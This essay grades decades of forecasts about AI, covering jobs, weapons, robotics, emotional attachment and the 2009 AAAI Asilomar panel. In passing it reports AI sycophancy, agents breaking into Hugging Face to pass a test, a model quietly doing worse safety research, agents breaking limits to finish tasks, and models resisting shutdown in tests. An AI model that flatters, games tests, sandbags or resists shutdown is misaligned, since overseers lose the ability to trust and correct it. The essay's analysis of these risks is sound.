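Brain expected computers to become at least a thousand times more powerful every 20 years, so that a $1,000 home computer would match the human brain by the 2040s. He thought robots mainly lacked vision, and that researchers would make significant progress on it within 20 years. Manufacturers would then put the computer into a humanoid body like the one Honda had already built. A $10,000 robot would replace three part-time workers and pay for itself in four months. New kinds of job would not help the unemployed, because robots could quickly fill those too.

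He gave more dates than most popular writers did. One of them comes from his follow-up, *Robotic Nation FAQ*.

| What Brain expected | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment that grows and that nobody can stop | About 2013 | Did not hold up |
| Five million American retail jobs lost to automated checkouts and kiosks | 2016 | Did not hold up |
| A $500 games machine that performs about 10 trillion operations per second | 2020 | Held up |
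| Significant progress in computer vision | About 2023 | Held up |
| Robots on sale that see, hear, move and handle objects roughly as well as people | 2025 | Held up in part |
| Robots start replacing workers in large numbers, beginning with fast food | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| More than half of the American workforce unemployed | 2055 | Not yet due |

Brain's prediction about the games machine was remarkably accurate on price and speed. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020 for $499 and performs about 10 trillion operations per second, but he expected a terabyte of memory, roughly 60 times what the console has. His warning of unstoppable unemployment counts as a false alarm, because American shops employed slightly more people in 2016 than in 2001, and US unemployment fell every year from 2013 to 2019. He had taken the weak job market of 2003 as proof that automation was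 already permanently destroying jobs.

The prediction about robots in 2025 was partly right because humanoids did reach the market. The Chinese company Unitree offered one for under $6,000 that year, well below the price Brain gave for 2030. It could walk and do cartwheels, but it wasn't capable of jobs such as cleaning a bathroom.

Techdirt's *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?* (2003) dismissed the forecast as oversimplified and unlikely. It argued that automation removes tedious jobs and creates more fulfilling ones, and compared Brain's fear to the prediction of a "paperless office", which had been followed by offices using more paper than ever. For the whole economy, that reply has been right for 23 years. The comparison is weaker now, because American offices later cut their use of paper substantially, so the prediction started to come true after failing for decades.

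### Jobs in 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is very far from Brain's future, but the improvement is less healthy than it looks. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, yet the survey of households shows no rise in the number of people with jobs. The labour force shrank by about a million instead. (A separate survey of employers shows modest growth over the year, then none in November.)

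The unemployment rate does not count people who have given up looking for work, but there are too few of them to hide mass unemployment. About 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, and adding all of them to the unemployed would give a rate of about 7%. Only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But in occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in work less exposed to AI. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather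 than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated where AI replaces human tasks instead of helping with them.

AI is a plausible but unproven cause of that gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies and computing jobs, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. However, it shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

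Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in government survey data and did not find it. Unemployment among recent US graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made no real difference. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes a different one lowers employment in the exposed occupations without raising unemployment.

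Call centres are a good place to look for an early effect on jobs, since chatbots also answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or declined while other office employment has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

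Of the call-centre workers in those countries who moved on, about half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into the better-paid technical roles that are still expanding. The new jobs that Brain's critics promised exist, but few of the people who lose their jobs get them.

Even here the losses are uneven. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which many people expected to be among the first hurt by AI, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that total includes many jobs outside call centres.

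Companies' own explanations for job cuts are weaker evidence. Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 28% of them, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000 jobs, or one for every 7,800 workers in the country. Announced cuts for the year to date were down 41%. Companies also have a reason to mention AI, since investors would rather hear about automation than about poor sales.

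### Workers' share of income

Brain also thought the gains from automation were already going to the wealthy and that robots would "turbocharge" this. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that workers' share of US business income hit a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. By a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

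Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the business measure back to 1947. It peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stood between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the decline had happened before anyone could use ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says recent productivity gains also predate AI. AI may have contributed to the last point or two, but we can't tell from these figures.

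Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, told an audience at Yale in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers, especially younger ones, in some sectors, and warned that rapid change could be hard to adjust to.

The fear that machines will take over human work has held up in part. AI is probably reducing demand for workers in some occupations, though not across the economy. The further claim, that people with nothing left to sell will be unable to pay for what they need, can't be judged yet because machines still can't do most work.

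Brain's reasons fared worse than that grade suggests. He expected robots to take jobs in construction, cleaning and fast food, and thought their inability to think creatively would not matter. So far, AI has put pressure on office work instead. A teenager who believed his forecast in 2003, and chose programming over a manual trade because of it, would have entered the kind of work that has come under pressure.

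### Hibbard's list

In August 2010, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, discussed Brain's essays in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010). He agreed with the experts of the time that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* were unrealistic. He also accepted that machines would probably serve people, "but not necessarily all humans", and he worried about whom they would serve. The article appeared slightly too late to count as a warning from before 2010, but it conveniently collects the decade's other fears.

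He listed four dangers: mass unemployment, loss of privacy, robot armies that would make dictators unassailable, and unstable financial markets. The warning about privacy held up. Police forces in many countries now use AI to recognise faces, for example. But computers were already eroding privacy in 2010, so the prediction was easy. The warning about markets was easier still, because the flash crash had happened three months earlier.

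Hibbard's deeper fear was inequality of intelligence. He worried that if people could buy better minds, and better minds earned more money, the poor could never catch up. It is too early to judge this fear, since it depends on machines or enhanced brains far more intelligent than ordinary people. So far, cheap AI models have tended to match the expensive ones after some months.

His forecast of how machines would learn language was better than any of these. He pointed to IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing program that had learned from the statistics of enormous amounts of text. He expected more powerful machines to extend the method by linking language to sight and other senses, which is roughly what the leading models of 2026 do.

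### Machines that kill

Warwick's defence network, which fires first, is the most extreme version of the fear about weapons. By the 2000s, American forces were flying armed drones over Afghanistan and Iraq, and the warnings had become more practical. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a judge on the television show *Robot Wars*, argued in the Guardian that no robot could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. He wanted international rules before armies let machines decide whom to kill.

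The political scientist P. W. Singer doubted that keeping a person "in the loop" would help much. In *Wired for War* (2009) he cited the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. A person had to authorise the shot, but by Singer's account the crew trusted the ship's computer, which had labelled the plane a fighter, over other information indicating that it wasn't one.

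These warnings contain three claims.

**Armed forces will use AI to choose targets.** This fear held up. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

**Weapons will attack without a person's approval.** This fear partly held up, though some weapons could already do this before the warnings. Since 1980, the US Navy has had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Automated attacks on people are newer and more disputed. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone capable of choosing its own targets had been used against retreating fighters in Libya. They did not say whether it had acted on its own or killed anyone. In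 Ukraine, some drones steer themselves on the final approach after an operator has picked the target.

**One fear was that automated systems would start or escalate wars on their own.** No publicly known war has begun this way, and governments decided to start the war in Iran. Warwick's version requires a much more intelligent system than any army has, so it is too early to judge.

The worst reported error of the Iran war, a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children, bears on Singer's point. Newsweek describes press reports, based on American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

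Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Outdated intelligence can lead to deaths without AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on old maps. But the two explanations for Minab are compatible, because a system that produces targets faster leaves people less time to notice that the information about one of them is old. If 1,000 targets had to be checked in 24 hours, one person working nonstop would have under 90 seconds for each, while fifty people working in parallel would have over an hour. Whether human approval meant anything therefore depends on how many people checked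 the targets and what they could see. Outsiders cannot judge that until the Pentagon publishes its findings, so Minab should not count as a proven case of either Sharkey's fear or Singer's.

### Minds before bodies

In the film *I, Robot* (2004), robots deliver parcels and walk dogs, and a detective belittles one by asking whether it can write a symphony. Today's AI has the opposite strengths. Language models can write essays and prove mathematical theorems, while household robots still struggle with laundry. Most films shared the detective's mistaken assumption that machines would find physical chores easier than intellectual work. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which talks and plays chess but has no body apart from the ship, is a famous exception.

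Hans Moravec had explained the difficulty in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could already do well at draughts and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and, in his view, seems difficult mostly because people are not yet good at it.

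That explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. There are also practical reasons why language and mathematics came first.

Language models learn from text, and people had already put an immense amount of it online. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of words. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. There was no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, so robotics companies have to collect that data themselves, often by having people operate robots remotely.

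Practice is also slower for robots. A computer can check a proof or run a program automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A robot practises in real time and breaks things. Simulated practice is much faster, but simulators model cloth, friction and soft objects poorly. Mistakes also do more harm, because a programmer can correct a bad line of code before anyone runs it, but a robot can't reverse a physical mistake such as dropping a glass.

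The gap is closing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a robot, but it still means about one failure in every 25 attempts at a job that factories had made repetitive. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

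It is too early to judge the prediction of humanoid robot armies, including Hibbard's version, in which they keep dictators in power. Armies now use armed machines in enormous numbers, but most are cheap drones flown remotely by people. Killer robots in films looked human because actors had to play them.

### What popular accounts mostly missed

Some of the problems that AI caused in the 2020s barely appear in the famous warnings, though someone had foreseen most of these problems at least in part.

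**Emotional attachment.** In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum spent much of his later career warning about such reactions. The warning had reached British academics by 1995, when the philosopher Martin Cohen mentioned it in *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur*, a humorous Times Higher Education column about university computing. Cohen wrote that users had become "attached and dependent", and quoted Weizenbaum's discovery that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

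In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company, and other families brought similar cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to say how much a chatbot contributed to any one death. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

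OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or some 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Such signs are not the same as harm, but with this many people even rare harms matter.

Weizenbaum's warning held up, and so did his reason for it, which was that people would become attached to a program even if it was not intelligent. In 2009, a panel of AI scientists also raised the subject of machines that display emotion. Popular stories usually reversed the danger, as in Spielberg's *A.I.*, where the robot suffers from the attachment.

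In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun flattering users, praising almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Developers commonly train models on the answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

The well-known warnings of Warwick, Joy and Collins do not mention flattery by machines, although it appeared in both fiction and research. In Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot that must not harm humans tells everyone what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them, and the lies do far more damage. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University published an experiment called *Silicon sycophants*. They found that people flattered by a computer felt better and thought more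 highly of the computer, even when they knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done.

**Cheating on assigned tasks.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for a way to pass a test. Cheating is also common in less dramatic settings, though rates vary widely between models. In 25 scenarios that Gray Swan, a security company, ran for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

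Specialists had known for decades that programs can score well without doing the work the score is meant to measure. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which invented rules and rated their usefulness, produced a rule that earned a high rating by listing itself as a co-author of other rules' discoveries. The nearest popular idea was the genie that grants a wish too literally, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied to computers in the 1960s. But the genie still carries out the wish, and hardly anyone told the public to expect machines that would only appear to do what they were asked.

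In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. No well-known popular warning seems to have described this behavior. Machines in fiction often disobey on principle, but they tend to do so openly, as HAL does when it refuses to open the pod bay doors in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

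**Willing adoption.** More than a billion people use AI, mostly because they find it useful, and many of them tell it things they would not tell a friend. In most films, by contrast, machines seize power or a secretive company imposes them on everyone. Kaczynski did expect people to hand over decisions to machines because the results would be better. When a McDonald's employee asked Brain's children whether they would like to try the new ordering system, they screamed, "Yeah!" But Brain concentrated on what employers would do with the machines and gave little thought to what customers might want from them.

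### Why the omissions matter

Scoring only the fears that people voiced measures how often they were right, but not how much they overlooked. Someone whose only warning in 2000 was that criminals would use AI to extort money would have a perfect record, but would have been no help in anticipating other dangers.

The first measure requires a list of old predictions to check against what happened. Finding out who predicted the real dangers, which is the second measure, requires a list of past events or present dangers instead. The five omissions above are unsuitable for that list because they were chosen for being missing from most popular accounts, so counting them would be unfair to those accounts.

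The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large panel chaired by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides a fairer list because it was not compiled with old fears in mind. It discusses 13 kinds of risk from general-purpose AI. The six popular fears clearly match three of them: loss of control, damage to the labour market and cyberattacks. Hibbard's list also covers a fourth, privacy. The popular fears do not cover fake content used against individuals, manipulation of public opinion, biased decisions, unreliable answers, copyright or AI's effect on the environment.

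Three out of 13 is only a rough figure. It weights all risks equally, although losing control of AI could matter more than the other 12 together. The report also concerns general-purpose AI, so the fear about weapons had little chance of being counted. A different panel would have drawn up a different list. This one did not give emotional attachment its own heading, almost a year after Sewell Setzer's death. Experts with far more evidence than Warwick or Joy could therefore still underrate a danger that Weizenbaum had described in the 1970s.

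Popular fears were mostly about powerful machines acting against people's wishes. They left out flattery and attachment, which require little intelligence and come from machines that give people what they want. A parent who took every famous warning of 2000 seriously would have watched for robots, weapons and computers that refused to switch off, but would not have been alarmed by a friendly program that was always willing to talk.

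## What AI researchers said to calm these fears

Mark Humphrys, who worked on animal-like machines, answered Kevin Warwick's warning within five months. In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen* (1997), he told a symposium in Cambridge that people who feared a robot takeover should go to a robotics conference and watch the machines try to walk. He had heard that the losing robot in that summer's football competition scored all five goals, three of them against itself.

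He thought machine minds were possible but would need a society to develop in. People grow up among parents, playmates and a culture, and a machine alone in a laboratory has none of these. He argued that nobody could make millions of robots and give them room to develop their own societies and languages, because "the planet is already full". He therefore expected the project to fail at around the level of *Homo erectus*.

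Humphrys was right that culture matters, since today's models get most of their abilities from human writing. But because they could learn from our culture, they didn't have to build their own, and software takes up very little physical space.

He also made some predictions, which he expected to laugh at later. One, that learning machines would become mainstream within thirty years, held up. Another, that cars would take drunk people home "like loyal horses", held up in part, since driverless taxis now do so in some cities. He expected the learning machines to be silent and animal-like, with language coming much later, and that did not hold up. It is too early to judge his main claim, that nobody then alive would see full AI.

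Journalists made a simpler case. American Heritage (2001) reported that thinking machines, once "right around the corner", were now far off. Its evidence was mostly the field's own failed forecasts. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest science had ever taken on. Sceptics also simplified old predictions. The magazine repeated Herbert Simon's promise of machines that could do any human work but left out his exceptions.

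The writer had been a judge in an annual Turing test contest and could always spot the computer after a couple of questions. One program, chatting about pets, said that guinea pigs were "about as smart as cucumbers". The article gave no date, so "far off" can't be judged right or wrong. Computers took another 24 years to converse convincingly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The article had also stressed that artificial neural networks had only thousands of neurons, an obstacle that companies were largely able to overcome by spending money.

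### What technologists expected of 2020

Pew and Elon University's survey of 2005 and 2006 collected reassurances from far more people, though most of them knew the internet better than AI. 54% of respondents rejected its scenario of technology escaping human control by 2020, and 42% accepted it. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet* (2006) describes the scenario as one in which nobody recognises the dangers "until it is impossible to reverse them" and change keeps accelerating along a "J-curve".

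Respondents could only agree or disagree with the whole scenario, but Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006) notes that many of the engineers who disagreed objected specifically to the phrase "impossible to reverse". David Clark of MIT expected agents to be both helpful and a nuisance, but wrote that "we will not lose control of our ability to regulate them". Hal Varian, of Berkeley and Google, called the scenario a great science fiction plot. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that replacing telephone operators with machines had not led to dangers and dependencies. Pekka Nikander, an engineer at Ericsson Research, argued that people could reverse any technical change as long as they controlled the police, though perhaps only through a social collapse.

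The organisers' publicity made the result sound more alarming than it was. A news release from Pew Research Center and Elon listed "the rise of autonomous machines that operate beyond human control" among the themes of the predictions, although most respondents rejected that scenario. Pew's summary correctly reported that a majority expected people to stay in charge, but then called the 42% minority a "significant majority".

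The majority was right, and the scenario did not come true by 2020. Software did much of the routine work of surveillance and tracking by then, but people could still change it or turn it off, and nobody has since identified an irreversible danger that went unnoticed that year. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, came closest to describing what has happened since. She wrote that people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent says the computer won't allow something.

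In December 2020 the organisers reviewed some of their old forecasts in *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020). They mention having asked whether humans could control technology, but they reviewed eight other topics, so the control question never got an official grade. Three of the eight came from the same survey as the control question, and the majority of respondents had a mixed record on them. The majority was roughly right that English would not displace other languages online. It was right about the spread of mobile networks but too hopeful about their cost. It was wrong to expect that virtual reality would make people more productive than working in the real world.

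Two of the experts interviewed for the review drew lessons that also apply to AI. Clark recalled how quickly apps and online video had spread once networks could carry them, and warned against assuming that something won't happen. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future said he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion because he and others had treated the mind as if it were only intelligence. Popular warnings about AI also largely overlooked its effect on emotion.

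### The panel at Asilomar

The most authoritative reassurance came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members named by AAAI include Andrew Ng, then at Stanford; Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of driverless cars; and Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI. None of the main early writers on AI risk was a member, although the panel's terms of reference cited Good and Vinge.

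Under its terms of reference, the panel was to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines and to separate "the myths and potential realities" in public anxieties. Horvitz thought the field would eventually have to make a statement, because technologists' talk of a singularity was getting louder. He thought this talk was starting to resemble religious belief in the Rapture.

The panel's members talked by phone and email for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the parallel too far. The biologists had suspended some of their research because it was moving so fast, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's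 progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the one on pace, popular concerns and control, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the third, whose subject seems to have changed. In July, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme note for a public briefing, listed that subject as the nature and timing of disruptive advances. The August report covers "shorter-term challenges" instead and gives no dates.

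Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

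### Two versions of the same meeting

Most people heard about the panel from the press before the interim report came out. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared online on 25 July and on the front page the next day. It opened with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and drones that came close to killing on their own. It described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed". Further down, it reported that they thought a computer like HAL was a long way off, and that they generally discounted centralised superintelligence and the idea that intelligence could arise spontaneously from the internet.

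The headline alone gave readers nearly the opposite impression of what Horvitz and Selman published a few weeks later. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the members, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) that the article read a bit like bad science fiction. But the newspaper also reported worries that the interim report played down or left out. It said the scientists agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, and that they saw a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs. The interim report does not discuss unemployment.

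The most useful account is MacGregor Campbell's New Scientist article *Smart machines* (2009). It reports that the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich said.

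McAllester disagreed with the message that his own subgroup recommended, or at least with its tone. He told Fortnow that computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. The first milestone he expected was easy conversation with computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became truly helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and repeats the process. Fortnow replied that human reasoning was beyond any machine and that a singularity would never come.

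### The panel's statements, graded

The rules for popular warnings apply here too.

| What the panel said | Grade |
|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely in the foreseeable future | Not yet due |
| A large-scale loss of control is unlikely | Held up for the systems built so far; not yet due for machines that surpass people |
| The internet is not about to become self-aware | Held up |
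| Human-level AI will take between 20 and 1,000 years | Not yet due |
| Malware may learn about its victims and use what it learns against them | Held up |
| Autonomous systems will raise disputes over who is liable | Held up |
| Machines that only appear to care will raise psychological and ethical problems | Held up |

The panel's near-term warnings were specific and mostly good. It worried that malicious software would gather information about people over a long period, then secretly use it to do them great harm. It knew of no case yet. By 2025 a criminal was using Claude to go through victims' finances and decide how much ransom to demand. The New York Times reported that members also asked what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passed for a person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which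 the other participants were fake.

Disputes over liability also arose. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

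Waltz's subgroup asked what would follow from systems that "appear to care and nurture" without having such feelings. Horvitz had built an example, a talking medical assistant that said, "Oh no, sorry to hear that," when a mother described her child's diarrhoea. A physician told him the empathy was a great idea, adding, "I have no time for that." Weizenbaum had raised the subject decades earlier, but few people in 2009 were urging psychologists and lawyers to study it. The later lawsuits over chatbots suggest that more people should have been.

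The request for research on verification was good advice and has become more urgent. OpenAI's test designers did not foresee that agents would set up their own message board, and AISI needed a separate investigation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's software project.

The panel did much worse on the pace of progress. A range of 20 to 1,000 years was so wide that it would have been almost useless to anyone planning ahead in 2009, and the interim report left it out. The report described progress as graceful and a little disappointing. Three years later, neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by large margins, and the field sped up. There had been a sign of this in June 2009, between the Asilomar meeting and the interim report, when panel member Ng and two colleagues at Stanford published a paper showing that graphics chips could train large neural networks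 many times faster than ordinary processors.

Some specialists already expected faster progress. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed people at a 2009 conference on human-level AI. According to destinyland's Slashdot post, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, 7 of the 21 experts expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel prize within 20 years. People who attend such a conference are likely to be optimists about AI, so this was no fairer a sample than the panel. But McAllester, who sat on the panel, thought something similar, and his view does not appear in the interim report.

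"Low likelihood" is also too vague to test. The panel gave no probability or time period, so "low" could mean 1% or 20%, and a 20% chance of catastrophe would not be reassuring. If Kevin Warwick is marked down for changing his dates, the panel should also be marked down for not giving any.

### How good the panel's reasons were

The panel had good grounds in 2009 for expecting slow progress. Computers still struggled to tell everyday objects apart. Minsky, Simon and others had predicted human-level machines within a few decades, and such predictions had kept failing since 1960. Seventeen years after the panel met, large-scale loss of control has still not occurred. The members also asked for technical work on the outcomes they thought unlikely, which most public sceptics of the time did not do.

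But slow progress is a reason to expect the danger later, not to think it unlikely. All the panel's members agreed that human-level AI was possible, and decades of disappointing robots are very weak evidence about whether people could control it once it arrived. Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for scientists' comfort but do not set it out, so nobody can check whether the panel had an argument about control or was relying on its view of the pace of progress.

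Campbell's reported reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, that no project was likely to lead to self-improving systems, was fair in 2009 but no longer holds. By 2026 the leading laboratories were openly using AI to do much of the work of building AI.

Hibbard quoted the "low likelihood" line in 2010 and objected that machines far more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He argued that the public therefore needed to debate them without relying on film plots or assurances of human control.

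### What the members said later

Mitchell told the New York Times that he had gone into the meeting very optimistic, thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. But he said he came out wanting to speak up, particularly about how much personal data companies were collecting.

Ng has stayed closest to the panel's message. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he argued that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. No AI has come close to causing extinction, so he may still prove right about the danger. But the Mars comparison was a poor guide to timing, because within about ten years developers needed working methods for stopping agents that ignored their limits.

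Dietterich came to take the risks more seriously but still doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. In a 2015 article for the Association for Computing Machinery, he and Horvitz argued that the idea went against what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning, though they accepted that systems which redesign themselves might make large jumps in ability. They also listed the risk that a machine would carry out an instruction too literally, which they named after the sorcerer's apprentice.

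Horvitz has changed the most. He received an AAAI prize in early 2015, soon after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes his response to the idea that people would lose control of some kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." By then he had also launched a Stanford University study meant to follow AI's effects for a hundred years. In April 2023, he and 18 other current and former AAAI leaders signed a letter about the technology's risks and benefits.

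Horvitz is now Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In February 2026 he called for governance of AI and told an audience at Stanford that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He has also written an article for Science with Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL, listed on Horvitz's website as *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*. They warn that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people understand AI less and less while it understands them more and more, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Horvitz had raised part of this worry in 2009, when he told Campbell that people were close to building systems too complex and opaque for anyone to understand.

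## How much weight each group's intuitions have earned

Some of the old warnings came true, but not for the reasons given at the time. Some of the reassurances have held mainly because nobody has yet built the machines they were about. The main grades are compared below.

| Fear | Group | What they expected | Result | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Popular writers | Robots will rebuild themselves without people | Not yet due | Held up in part: faster chips mattered, but so did new training methods |
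| Self-improvement | Early risk writers | AI will speed up AI research, then run away | Speed-up held up; runaway not yet due | Held up in part: AI does help build AI, but nobody knows whether the gains compound |
| Self-improvement | Mainstream researchers | No intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future | Not yet due | No longer holds: laboratories now use AI to build AI |
| Contempt | Popular writers | Superior machines will despise people | Not yet due; did not hold up for today's systems | Did not hold up: models pick up contempt from human writing |
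| Contempt | Early risk writers | Machines will harm people through indifference | Held up in part | Held up in part: models broke limits to finish tasks |
| Switching off | Popular writers | Machines will resist | Held up in part, in tests | Fear of death did not hold up |
| Switching off | Early risk writers | Machines will resist | Held up in part, in tests | Held up in part: models protected their tasks |
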